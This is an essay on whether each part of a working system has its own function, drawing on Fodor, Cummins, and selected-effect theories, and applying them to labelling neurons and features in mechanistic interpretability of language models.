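# Does every part of a working system have its own function? Fodor's argument, functional analysis, and the neurons and features of neural networks

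## What it means for each part to have its own function

Functional analysis is a way of explaining what a system can do by dividing it into parts, working out what each part can do, and showing how the organisation of the parts produces the larger ability. Physiologists use it to explain digestion, engineers use it to explain machines, and many computer scientists now try to use it to explain artificial neural networks. Each part of a particular system may have a function that sets it apart from the other parts, but this does not follow from the fact that the system as a whole does something. People who use functional analysis easily assume that it does.

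Roughly, a part is any piece into which someone divides a system for study, and two people may divide the same system differently. For now, we can take a rough definition of function from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1965 paper *Explanations in Psychology*, where a part's function is the role it plays in the characteristic activities of the whole. In Fodor's example, the role of an engine's camshaft is to open the valves. Philosophers disagree about why pumping counts as a function of the heart while its thumping sound does not, but nothing in this section depends on who is right.

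### From the whole to its parts

The inference has one premise and one conclusion:

Premise: This system does F.

Conclusion: Each part of this system has a function of its own.

Logicians call this kind of argument the fallacy of division. It assigns a property of a whole to its parts without further grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry gives the example of an excellent investigative team, whose members need not all be excellent researchers because some essential members may do administrative or support work.

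Some properties pass from whole to part, which is why the mistake is easy to make. A white chair has white legs, but a heavy chair may have a light lining. In *The fallacies of composition and division*, van Eemeren and Grootendorst explain that a property passes safely only if it involves no comparison and does not depend on how the parts fit together. "Heavy" involves a comparison, since it means heavy for a chair, and whether a jigsaw puzzle is "rectangular" depends on how its pieces fit together. The Fallacy Files website uses Nelson Goodman's word "dissective" for properties that every part shares with its whole. Invisibility is dissective, but visibility is not, since visible people are made of invisible atoms.

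Take a bicycle, and let F be "carries a rider". This property depends on how the parts are arranged, because a crate of loose bicycle parts carries nobody. People don't infer that a single spoke carries a rider, but they do infer the more general claim that each part has some function because the whole bicycle has one. That inference also fails, because a bicycle still works with an empty lamp bracket left on its handlebar after the owner threw the lamp away. Saying that each part has a function "of its own" is a further claim that depends on how the parts compare with one another, and a premise about the whole bicycle contains no information about that.

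An invalid argument can still have a true conclusion. The parts of a simple corkscrew do each have their own function, since the spiral grips the cork, the handle gives the hand something to pull on, and neither does the other's job, but we know this from looking at corkscrews, not from the argument. One can also repair the argument by adding a premise, for example that whoever built the system gave every part a separate task. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst treat part-and-whole arguments this way, as having an unspoken premise that may or may not be true. A corkscrew's manufacturer could vouch for the premise, but nobody can do so for a neural network because, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out, developers design only the training process and do not need to understand the mechanisms it produces.

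### Four claims in one sentence

"Each part has its function" sounds like one claim. It runs together at least four:

- No idle parts: every part has some function.
- No duplicates: no two parts have the same function.
- One function each: no part has more than one function.
- Same function everywhere: a part's function does not change with the context.

Let f(p) be the set of part p's functions. "No idle parts" means that f(p) is never empty. "No duplicates" means that f(p) and f(q) share no members when p and q are different parts. "One function each" means that f(p) has at most one member, and "same function everywhere" means that f(p) is the same in every context.

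A bicycle with a back-pedal brake shows how these differ. Every spoke helps hold the rim in place under tension, so none is idle, but they all have the same function. The tyres have two functions, gripping the road and cushioning the ride, and these stay the same wherever the bicycle goes. The pedals drive the rear wheel when the rider pushes forwards and brake it when the rider pushes backwards, so their function changes with the context. The lamp bracket is idle. The bicycle carries its rider perfectly well even though its parts differ in these ways.

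Both wheels carry weight, so they share a function, and "no duplicates" is strictly false of them. But only the front wheel steers and only the rear wheel drives, so each also has a distinguishing function, which is a function that the other parts lack. Someone who says that a part has "its own" function usually means a distinguishing function, and usually hopes for "one function each" as well.

All four claims depend on how finely one describes functions. The spokes of a wheel are duplicates if each one's function is described as "holds the rim under tension", but not if it is described as "pulls on this particular point of the rim". If descriptions include a part's exact location, "no duplicates" is true of any system, since no two parts sit in the same place, and the claim is uninformative. At the other extreme, "helps to carry the rider" makes all the working parts duplicates. The choice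 of parts matters too, because if each wheel counts as a single part, the identical spokes are no longer on the list. So a claim that some part has a distinguishing function has definite content only once someone has fixed both the list of parts and the level of description, preferably before looking at the results.

### How an artificial network is built

An artificial neural network is a very long calculation that contains adjustable numbers. Its basic unit is the neuron, which shares little more than a name with a brain cell. A neuron takes in a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a number of its own, a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function g:

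a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output a is the neuron's activation. One common choice of g turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Suppose a neuron uses this g and has the weights 2 and −1 and the constant 0. The inputs 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 = 5, so its activation is 5. The inputs 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so its activation is 0. Training sets the weights, rather than an engineer choosing them. It adjusts them in many small steps, each of which brings the network's outputs a little closer to the desired ones.

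Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from earlier ones. For any input, the activations of one layer form a list of numbers called the activation vector. If the layer had only two neurons, one could draw that vector as a point on graph paper, with the first neuron's activation running east and the second's north. A direction in activation space is then a direction on the paper. East represents the first neuron active alone, and north-east represents both neurons equally active. To find how far a vector reaches along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. For example, the vector (3, 4) reaches 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A real layer has thousands of neurons and so thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

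*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives a reason to think that the directions of single neurons are special. The function g acts on each neuron's sum separately, so the architecture treats these directions differently from those in between. The paper adds that a network may still use the in-between directions. Researchers call a direction a feature when they think that it stands for something or that the network uses it. They built sparse autoencoders to search for features that overlap because the layer has more features than dimensions, which is called superposition.

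Language models such as those behind chatbots are mostly transformers, a type of neural network. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe how a transformer processes text. The model turns each word or piece of a word into a vector. These vectors pass through the layers in a shared channel called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. At the end, the model converts the result into a score for every possible next word. The neurons are in layers called MLP layers. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) defines a neuron as one unit of such a layer, working on a single position in the text and outputting one number.

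Attention heads move information from one position to another. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". One half of an attention head's calculation matches the second "Aunt" with the first and so picks out the word that followed the first, "Sally". The other half copies information from "Sally" to the current position, where it helps the model predict "Sally" again.

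The parts of a language model could be its neurons, attention heads, whole layers or directions. Neurons and heads are the obvious choice because the architecture already separates them, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) observes that such components often don't correspond to any clear functional role. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reasonably concludes that the choice of part is itself a hypothesis, which the evidence may overturn.

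### Labels for neurons

Interpretability researchers try to understand what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Those who work on mechanistic interpretability typically divide a network into components, then form and test a hypothesis about the function of each one.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) states the premise behind this work, that "internal components of neural networks adopt specific roles after training". This is very close to the conclusion of the inference above. It is harmless as a working hypothesis, but inferring it merely from the network's good performance would be the fallacy of division.

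A typical result has the form "this neuron detects X". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for saying that a neuron detects the word "blue". The neuron's activation must be large whenever the word at the current position is "blue", it must stay near zero otherwise, and changing it artificially must shift the model's output towards or away from things to do with blue. The third condition matters because a neuron could track "blue" faithfully while nothing later in the calculation depended on it. Hu and colleagues distinguish between information that an observer could read from a network's activations and information that the network uses.

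This standard covers only two of the four claims. "Whenever" and "otherwise" apply to all possible text, so the neuron must have one function and keep it everywhere. That is demanding, because researchers can only check samples of text. But a neuron could fully meet the standard even if ten other neurons did exactly the same thing and its neighbours did nothing. A well-supported label gives a neuron a function, but researchers must look at the other neurons to learn whether that function is a distinguishing one.

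Actual labels are less tidy than "blue". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists one neuron whose label is the German word "kalter" and its variants in descriptions of cold weather, including the Spanish "fria". Bereska and Gavves mention the possibility of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, which would contradict the idea that each neuron has one function. Sometimes a function belongs to a group of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a set of 28 neurons in one layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that together carry out addition in base 10. Even if the group adds numbers, the claim that each of the 28 has its own share in the sum needs separate evidence.

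*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes a pioneering attempt to produce such labels in bulk. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write a label for every neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL. To score each label, they gave it to a language model with a piece of text, had the model predict the neuron's activation at each word, and compared the predictions with the real activations. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The labels may have been poor, or most of the neurons may have no short description. Feldhus and Kopf also warn that a high score may partly reflect the skill of the predicting model. Even when a high score is deserved, the label describes what activates the neuron, not what effect its activation has later in the network.

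This matters because people want to rely on the lists. Sawant and Krejčí say that users in healthcare, law and autonomous driving need to be able to audit a model. A list of labeled parts can explain a model, or give some assurance about it, only if the labels describe the parts correctly and leave little out. Omissions are hard to notice. Barez and colleagues give the example of an analysis that correctly finds a place where the model retrieves facts about Paris but misses other routes by which those facts reach the output.

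Suppose a safety engineer wants to remove some dangerous knowledge from a model and finds the neuron with the matching label. If the model contains duplicates of that neuron, the knowledge will remain after the engineer deletes it. If the neuron has other functions, deleting it will damage abilities not covered by the label. If its function varies with context, a label that was accurate on every test prompt may be wrong for the prompts that users type in. The neurons without labels may be idle, or they may perform the function the engineer is looking for, and the engineer can't tell which from the list of labels alone.

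## The car engine and Fodor's argument

Fodor's camshaft example comes from a paper about psychology. Fodor asked what psychologists are doing when they explain behaviour by memories, motives or beliefs, and concluded that a complete explanation has two phases. In the first, a psychologist describes the organism's inner states purely by their role in producing behaviour. In the second, someone works out which mechanism in the nervous system has those states.

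Suppose a man leaves abruptly because he has remembered another engagement. His remembering explains why he left, and an observer who knew about the engagement might have predicted it. But this explanation contains no information about his nerves. It attributes to him whatever inner state would account for his behavior, without specifying what in him has that state. In Fodor's account, researchers work on phase one and study the brain at the same time, and a phase-one theory fails if the nervous system could not have the states it requires.

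Many mechanisms fit the same phase-one theory. Fodor quotes the psychologist J. A. Deutsch on a machine that learns, in which something must change and stay changed. This could be a switch arm coming to rest, a relay that holds itself closed, or any other device that can move from one steady state to another. An experimenter could not tell which from the machine's behaviour.

A simpler machine, a barrier that opens after every third coin, shows how this applies to parts. A phase-one theory gives the barrier three states (no coins in, one coin in, two coins in) and a rule that each coin moves it to the next state, with the third coin opening the barrier and restarting the count. One builder makes the barrier with a wheel that turns a third of a circle for each coin. Another uses three relays, only one of which carries current at any time. Both barriers respond to coins in the same way. The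 second has a separate relay for each state, but in the first all three states are positions of a single wheel, and no part has the function of registering "two coins in".

### Valve lifters and camshafts

A camshaft is a rotating rod with lobes that push an engine's valves open. "Valve lifter" describes its role, and "camshaft" names the object. Fodor argues that it makes no sense to ask what a valve lifter consists of in the way one asks what water consists of. A camshaft consists of metal and, eventually, of atoms, but "functions do not have parts". It does make sense to ask how a particular engine lifts its valves, and the answer will include the camshaft.

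The distinction is hard to see in everyday language because people name many objects after their functions. Asking what a can opener is made of makes sense only if "can opener" means the object, not its function. Fodor points out that anatomists also name things by function when they call a piece of brain tissue the "speech centre". People who use such a name can easily forget that somebody had to establish that the tissue has this function.

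Brigandt's *Bodily parts in the structure function dialectic* takes nearly the opposite view, that functions are parts of the body and can have further parts. The two views are closer than they look, because by "functions" Brigandt means activities and Fodor means roles. Activities clearly do have parts. In most petrol engines, each cylinder draws in fuel and air, compresses the mixture, burns it and pushes out the exhaust. But the same piston is involved in all four stages, so dividing up the activity does not divide up the mechanism.

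In the 1965 paper, Fodor separates functions from the objects that perform them, but he also writes that a successful functional analysis requires an appreciation of what the functioning of each part contributes to the whole. This seems to mean that no part is idle, and it might be misread as saying that every part contributes something different.

The two remarks are compatible if the second describes a finished explanation rather than a law about systems. In Rubner's (2023) formal version of such an explanation, a system S can do something because it contains certain parts or processes, each of these has one or more functions, and S would do it if they all fulfilled their functions. The explanation lists only the parts it needs, so every part on the list has a function because the explainer left the others off. The formula also allows several listed parts to have the same function.

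### Function and mechanism in Fodor's later work

In several later works Fodor came close to saying that a system's abilities do not reveal what its parts are for. One of his early ideas suggests the opposite. The article *Fodorian Philosophy of Psychology* credits him with first describing, in 1968, a method that treats the mind as an intelligent little person in the head, made up of smaller and stupider little people, and so on down to ones that are completely mechanical. The method only requires the little people to be stupider than the whole they make up, so they could all be identical, although it is natural to imagine each with a different job.

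Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, attacked the idea that every science must eventually reduce to physics. His main example was Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good. If the law is true, it covers payments made with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically. Fodor thought it entirely possible that the nervous system also achieves the same psychological end by many different neural means. If so, any attempt to pair neural structures with psychological functions is bound to fail. Fodor mentioned that the physiological psychologist Karl Lashley believed something similar about the nervous system, but didn't say that anyone had shown it to be true.

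The closest passage I could point a sceptic to would be one about chess.

 

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) discusses Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, who believed that the mind has separate powers for such things as music and mathematics, each with its own organ in the brain. Gall argued, among other things, that if Jones is good at mathematics and awful at metaphysics, and Smith is the reverse, the two abilities must depend on different mechanisms. Fodor replies that each ability might instead draw on a different mix of the same general capacities. For example, top chess players remember the positions of chess pieces better than they remember other things, but this advantage disappears when the pieces are arranged in a way that makes no sense in the game. Fodor concludes that the players remember the positions because they understand them, so there is no need for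 a separate chess memory. He also identifies a memory system by what it does and leaves open whether any area of the brain is specific to it.

Fodor's *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) contains a related argument against evolutionary psychologists. According to Okasha's *Fodor on Cognition, Modularity, and Adaptationism*, Fodor denies that one can validly infer from the mind being an adaptation that it consists largely of modules, which are specialised mechanisms of a particular kind. He accepts the reverse inference, from modules to adaptation, except in the case of language. The premise that the mind is an adaptation is stronger than "the system does F", because it adds that natural selection shaped the system. If the stronger premise isn't enough to establish modules, the weaker one isn't either. However, a module in Fodor's sense is more than a part with its own function, so this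 argument doesn't establish the general claim about parts.

### The argument in steps

The general argument is therefore a reconstruction, and its wording is not Fodor's:

Premise 1: What a system does leaves open which mechanism does it.

Premise 2: For some F, there is a mechanism that does F even though some of its parts have no function of their own.

Premise 3: One statement entails another only if the first cannot be true while the second is false.

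Conclusion: "This system does F" does not entail "each part of this system has a function of its own".

Premise 3 is just the definition of "entails". Fodor defends premise 1 at length, but it doesn't establish premise 2, because every mechanism that can do F might have specialised parts, only different ones in each case. For example, an electromagnet instead of a camshaft could lift an engine's valves, and both devices might consist entirely of parts with separate jobs. Nor does the argument strictly need premise 1, since premises 2 and 3 are enough for the conclusion. Given premise 1, though, it is unsurprising that examples of the required kind exist.

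The four pistons in a four-cylinder engine all do the same job, so the engine is a fair example. But someone could object that each piston sits in a different cylinder and fires at a different moment. Parts that one could swap without making any difference would be a better example.

### Five identical voters

Suppose that five identical sensors detect whether the pressure in a tank is too high. Each one outputs yes or no, and an alarm sounds if at least three output yes. If each sensor is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99.1% of the time, so the group reaches an accuracy that no single sensor can.

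Any two sensors can change places without affecting the alarm, and all five have equal influence. One sensor's vote settles the result only when the other four split two against two. Those four can vote in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways, and 6 of these (37.5%) are even splits. Even splits are much rarer in practice with sensors this accurate (about 5% of the time), but the figure is still the same for all five.

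Removing any one sensor, and settling ties with a coin toss, lowers the accuracy to 97.2%. Each sensor therefore contributes to the whole, as Fodor's 1965 description of functional analysis requires, but none contributes anything that the others don't. This refutes the claim that there are no duplicates. It doesn't refute the other claims, because each sensor has exactly one function and keeps it in every context. The counterexamples to those claims are the bicycle's lamp bracket, tyres and pedals.

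The part that counts the votes does have a function of its own, but the conclusion under attack was that *each* part has one, and the five sensors don't. Casting the third vote doesn't give the third sensor a distinguishing function either. If it changes places with the fourth, the same description applies to the other sensor and the alarm works exactly as before.

The sensors do differ on particular occasions. In a three-to-two vote, each of the three sensors in the majority is decisive and the other two are not. Someone who studied only that vote might conclude that the three have a special role, but they differ from the other two only in how they happened to vote that time.

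In *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism*, Haugeland (1978) contrasts a bundle of optical fibres with systems whose specialised parts interact. The bundle can carry an image from one end to the other because every fibre carries a dot of light and the fibres keep the same arrangement at both ends. To explain this, one needs only the ability that all the fibres share and their arrangement. Explaining a system of interacting, specialised parts requires describing what each kind of part does and how the parts work together.

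The five sensors fall somewhere between the two. Like the fibres, they all do the same thing, but their votes have to be combined, whereas each fibre could carry its dot without the others. Position also matters more in the bundle, because moving one end of a fibre puts its dot of light in the wrong part of the image. As with the bicycle's spokes, the fibres differ in function only if the description includes their positions.

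*Haugeland on Systems* reports Haugeland's later definition of a system as a relatively independent whole made up of components. These are relatively self-contained portions that interact with each other only through interfaces, which are points of contact where the interactions are reliable and fairly simple. The article objects that this definition suits some electronic systems much better than some biological ones. Even where it applies, it doesn't require the components to have different functions, so the five sensors and their counter satisfy it.

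### Where is the carburettor?

In September 1999 Fodor wrote a column about brain imaging for the *London Review of Books*. Newspapers were full of coloured maps showing which areas of the brain were active during various tasks, and he wondered why anybody cared. Understanding how a car engine works includes knowing that the carburettor mixes petrol with air. But Fodor asked why it matters where in the engine the carburettor is, unless you want to take it out.

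He did think it mattered *whether* different mental functions have their own places in the brain. If they do, that suggests the brain may perform them in different ways. If any area can do almost anything, different kinds of thinking may use much the same machinery. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for centuries over whether the mind works in one way or many, and Fodor said he didn't know who was right.

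Three readers responded with letters. Graham Kemp, of the University of Liverpool, agreed that the carburettor's location explains nothing by itself, but thought it would be useful to discover that the carburettor is connected to the inlet port. Steven Rose, of the Open University, argued that a theory of mind and brain needs brain scanners, but warned that a region active when we think about teapots is only part of a system that enables us to do so, not the place where the brain stores teapots. Benjamin Martin Bly, a colleague of Fodor's at Rutgers University, pointed out that Fodor had complained the year before that nobody knew which brain structures our cognitive capacities depend on. Bly wrote that imaging could help to find out, including when a capacity depends on several regions working together. Fodor answered in January 2000 that mapping which areas light up at the thought of teapots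 is different from investigating how the mind depends on the brain, which takes a hypothesis and not just a camera.

Kemp's letter seems to me the best reply.

 

Fodor's question sounds rhetorical because we already know what a carburettor does. We don't start with that knowledge about a brain region, and its location and connections are some of the best clues to its function. But Fodor and Rose are right that a region's activity during a task doesn't establish its function. Nobody in the exchange defended the inference from "the brain can think about teapots" to "some part of the brain is for thinking about teapots", though Bly said that the belief in a separate module for each class of thoughts was "all too common".

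Fodor's example is the carburettor, which most modern petrol engines don't have. Many instead have an injector for each cylinder, and the injectors all do the same job of spraying in fuel. A driver who knows only that the engine burns a mixture of petrol and air would have to look under the bonnet to find out whether a single part does the mixing.

### Evidence for specialised parts

Fodor himself believed that some parts of the mind are specialised. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, argues that perception relies on modules, which are cut off from much of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after one has measured them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* entry lists nine features of such systems, including a fixed neural architecture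 and characteristic ways of breaking down. Fodor cites the aphasias and agnosias, disorders of language and of recognition, as examples of these breakdowns. He held that higher thought, such as problem solving, is typically associated with diffuse neural structures. Both claims can be disputed, but Fodor supported them with evidence from illusions and disorders rather than deducing them from the fact that people can see and think.

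Other researchers expect many more specialised parts. Pinker (2005), in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, describes the mind as a set of faculties specialised for solving different adaptive problems. *Modularity in Cognition* argues that critics overlook this specialisation, which was the main reason for talking about modules. Carruthers, in *The Mind Is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, proposes using "module" in the loose everyday sense of an "isolable functional sub-component", as when a company has separate units that perform distinct functions. The units of a company that is modular in this sense have distinct functions by definition, but researchers still have to show that the company, or the mind, is modular.

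The best way to repair the inference is to add a premise about how the system arose. McShea's *Parts as Proxies* offers one for organisms. It defines a part as having many internal connections and some isolation from its surroundings. To perform a function, a group of components must coordinate, which takes internal connections, and avoid outside interference, which takes isolation. Evolution should therefore tend to produce parts that correspond to functions. McShea presents these as assumptions to be examined and perhaps tested. Even if they hold, they give us reason to expect that a well-bounded part has some function, but much less reason to expect that no other part shares it. A red blood cell, for example, is a well-bounded part that carries oxygen, and it shares that function with trillions of others in the same body.

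## The heart and its sound: what makes an effect a function

A beating heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Most people would say that pumping is its function and thumping isn't, although the heart does both equally reliably. Fodor roughly defines a part's function as its role in the characteristic activities of the whole. This definition doesn't explain the difference, because making a noise is a characteristic activity too.

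Philosophers have two main accounts of what makes an effect a function. On the causal-role account, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that someone wants to explain. On the selected-effect account, it is the effect that led a selection process to keep or copy the part. On both accounts, pumping is usually a function of the heart and the thump is not, but the accounts disagree about broken hearts and about parts with no history of selection.

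### Hempel, Nagel and the spare kidney

Cummins (1975) developed the causal-role account in *Functional Analysis* by criticising two earlier philosophers, Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel. Hempel saw that "function" can't mean "effect", since the thump is an effect of the heartbeat but not its function. He proposed that a function is an effect that provides something the organism needs to work properly. Circulation qualifies because it supplies nutrients and removes waste.

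Hempel also assumed that a part's function should explain why the part is there. This would take an argument such as the following:

Premise 1: This animal is working properly.

Premise 2: It can work properly only if its blood circulates.

Premise 3: If it had a heart, its blood would circulate.

Conclusion: It has a heart.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because something else might be circulating the blood. Changing premise 3 to "its blood would circulate only if it had a heart" makes the argument valid but the premise false, since artificial pumps can also circulate blood. Hempel recognised this dilemma, but Nagel accepted the stronger premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* explains that Nagel took "the heart has the function of pumping blood" to mean that organisms with a circulation pump blood only if they have a heart.

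Cummins argues that Nagel's claim would fail even if it were limited to normal circumstances, in which no surgeon has interfered. Cummins's left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, yet he doesn't need it as long as the right one works. If a part had to be necessary to have a function, neither kidney would have one, and anatomists who had at first discovered only the left kidney would have been wrong in everything they said about its function. In any system with spare parts, a test for indispensable parts will miss every part that has a working duplicate.

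Cummins thinks that a part's function helps to explain how the system containing it can do something. In his view, Hempel and Nagel went wrong by using functions to explain why parts exist, which a function can do only when somebody put the part there on purpose. Suppose a stone fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic, and people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. The stone now has the function of indicating the time, but that isn't why it is there.

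We still have to choose the right effects. Appealing to "proper working" is circular, because something works properly when it performs its functions. We can't identify the right effects by whether they promote health or survival either. In some species of salmon, the sex organs kill the animal by performing their function. In overweight people, adrenaline helps remove harmful fat by speeding up the metabolism, but that isn't its function. And if flying stopped helping pigeons survive, we would still say that their wings have the function of enabling them to fly.

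### Cummins's definition

Cummins's model is an assembly line. The line can produce, say, a radio because each worker can complete a simpler task and the tasks happen in a certain order. Each worker can do many other things, but a worker's function on the line is whichever task we mention when explaining how the line produces radios. The general definition, slightly reworded, is this:

A part x has the function of doing φ in a system s, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to do ψ, if and only if

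- x can do φ in s, and
- A appropriately and adequately explains how s can do ψ, partly by appealing to x's capacity to do φ.

*Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* (Craver, 2001) uses the heart as an example. Here x is the heart, φ is pumping blood, s is the circulatory system, and ψ is delivering oxygen and calories to the body's tissues. The analysis A explains this delivery by combining the heart's pumping with what the arteries, valves and kidneys do.

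A function on this account is always relative to a capacity. If the assembly line also produces clocks, a worker's skill may be irrelevant to making the radios but essential to making the clocks. A function is also relative to an analysis, and Cummins later held that several analyses of one capacity can all be correct. His example was that a speaker's internal structure, if it fits one grammar, may also fit another.

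So what about the thump? Cummins imagines a biologist who wants to explain the "circulatory noise" of mammals. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, these sounds combine, and the heart gives the total its throb and its changing tempo. All of this is presumably true, and it seems to give the heart the function of making a throbbing sound. Cummins's response is that analyses differ in how much they explain, and that an analysis is more worth having to the extent that:

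- the capacities of the parts are less sophisticated than the capacity they explain;
- the capacities of the parts are different in type from the capacity they explain;
- the organisation of the parts is complex.

A computer does well on all three criteria, since its components merely store ones and zeros, yet a complicated arrangement of these components can solve logic problems. The circulatory noise does badly, because the analysis explains a noise by smaller noises and the organisation hardly matters. Talk of functions is therefore strained here, though not strictly wrong. Cummins admits that there is no sharp boundary and that this may disappoint philosophers.

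The thump can still have a function relative to another capacity. Craver suggests that it has one in medical diagnosis, or possibly in the development of a fetus's hearing.

### Wright's formula and natural selection

The selected-effect account holds that a part's function explains why the part is there, an idea Cummins rejected. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump, not because they make a sound, so only pumping is a function. Godfrey-Smith, in *Functions*, praises the simplicity of Wright's formula.

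The formula was too simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a man who grips an electrified pole and can't let go because of the current passing through his body. His grip continues because it lets the current through, so by Wright's formula that is the grip's function. Wright conceded the point and added the condition that the effect must be beneficial in some way.

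Others replaced the vague "because" with a selection process. Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory does not require this process to be biological evolution. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) gives a definition for physiology. In her view, a part's function is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and that caused natural selection to favour the genes for that type of part.

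Cummins had already argued that this can't work. In his view, mutation puts a heart into an animal's genetic plan regardless of what hearts do, and natural selection only removes bad plans. But this objection seems too strong. Selection can at least explain why a trait became common, and by removing some plans it also determines which ones later mutations can modify. Something as complicated as a heart arose over many rounds of mutation and selection, so what earlier hearts did is part of why animals have the hearts they have now.

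A trait can also lose a function. Natural selection favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but penguins' flippers don't have the function of flying. Some versions of the account therefore count only recent selection.

### Broken hearts and instant lions

Cummins's definition requires that the part *can* do φ. Taken literally, this implies that a heart loses the function of pumping as soon as it can no longer pump. The greatest advantage of Neander's selected-effect account is that it avoids this problem. On her account, a heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping because its ancestors pumped, and so it is malfunctioning.

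The selected-effect account is weakest when a part has no history of selection. Philosophers used to imagine a lion that comes into existence by a miracle. Its heart pumps blood as well as any other, but it has no ancestors that were selected for anything. The heart therefore has no function on the selected-effect account, although on the causal-role account it has the ordinary function of pumping blood.

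Millikan and Neander reply that scientific definitions don't have to fit every imaginable case, and Amundson and Lauder (1994) accept this in *Function Without Purpose*. Gold is the element with atomic number 79, even though people recognised gold long before they knew about atomic numbers. In the same way, William Harvey could discover in the seventeenth century what the heart does without knowing that natural selection gave it that function. This is a fair reply for biologists, because the organisms they study evolved, but it is less helpful for people who study systems with no evolutionary history. Bigelow and Pargetter, in *Functions*, avoid the problem by defining a part's function by its present tendency to help an organism survive and reproduce, but this definition is also hard to apply to things that do neither.

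### Are causal-role functions too cheap?

Critics of Cummins often complain that almost anything can have a function on his account. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes the causal-role account as treating any causal role within a complex system as a function, so the heart's pressure waves count as well as its contractions. Cummins's own definition is stricter, since it requires an adequate explanation of some capacity. But his three conditions for an interesting analysis are also loose. Craver thinks they list its symptoms without explaining what makes it interesting, and that Cummins doesn't explain what "different in type" or "less sophisticated" means.

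Craver's remedy is to say more about organisation, using tests from the philosopher William Wimsatt. Organisation matters more when the whole behaves differently if one swaps its parts, adds or removes some, or takes it apart and puts it back together, and when the parts affect one another. Stirring a glass of gin doesn't change its volume, and pouring some out merely leaves less. But a kidney can't take the place of a heart, and connecting the blood vessels in a different order would stop the circulation. Organisation matters much more in the circulatory system, so it makes more sense to ask what each part is for there than in the gin.

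Amundson and Lauder instead reply that biologists already use causal-role functions and need them. Functional anatomists measure what a bone, muscle or ligament can do, and some go further than Cummins and count as functions abilities that the animal never uses. Establishing a selected effect, by contrast, requires knowing what natural selection acted on in the distant past, which Amundson and Lauder say is virtually impossible to find out for any particular structure. An account that assigns functions freely may therefore be better than one that makes them almost undiscoverable.

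Craver also replies that a broken part can still have a function, which it gets from its type. We can recognise a diseased kidney as a kidney by its position, shape and connections, and then compare what it does with what kidneys generally do in the circulatory system. This seems right, but it changes Cummins's definition, which was about what a particular part can do. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that biologists who explain how bodies work use a notion of normal function, which isn't the notion of function Cummins originally defined.

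The last common complaint is that causal-role functions depend on the observer. Craver accepts that they do, because somebody has to choose the capacity to be explained. He even allows functions in harmful processes, such as cholesterol's role in the mechanism of heart disease. But the observer chooses only the question. Once a doctor has asked how blood reaches the tissues, whether the heart's pumping contributes is a matter of fact, which the doctor can get wrong. The dependence on an observer is more of a problem when the capacity goes unstated, because "The function of this part is φ" sounds complete and a reader may not notice that the capacity is missing.

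### Is a functional analysis an unfinished description of a mechanism?

We can apply Cummins's definition to a system without mentioning its parts. To explain how someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake, he lists the steps of a recipe, all of which the same cook carries out. Stirring has a function in the recipe even though no part of the cook has the function of stirring. Cummins and Fodor thought that psychologists could explain mental capacities this way and leave the brain to neuroscientists.

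In 2011 the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver objected that such an explanation is only a sketch of a mechanism. In a blog post about a draft of their paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini calls functional analyses "elliptical mechanistic explanations". A functional analysis describes what happens but leaves out which structures do it. Adding the structures makes it a full description of a mechanism, so on their view it is not a separate kind of explanation. Craver had already argued that if the boxes in a psychologist's diagram don't correspond to real components, the diagram merely redescribes what the system does or shows one way it might do it.

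The most detailed defence of autonomy is Weiskopf's *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011). One of its examples is JIM, a model of how people recognise objects. Its seven layers start with the edges in a line drawing, combine them into simple solid shapes such as cones and cylinders, and then classify the object. Like people, the model recognises objects well when their size changes but less well when the picture is rotated. To make distant units fire together, its designers added links that carry signals infinitely fast, though they knew that no brain contains such links. Weiskopf argues that the model still explains something, because distant brain regions do synchronise somehow.

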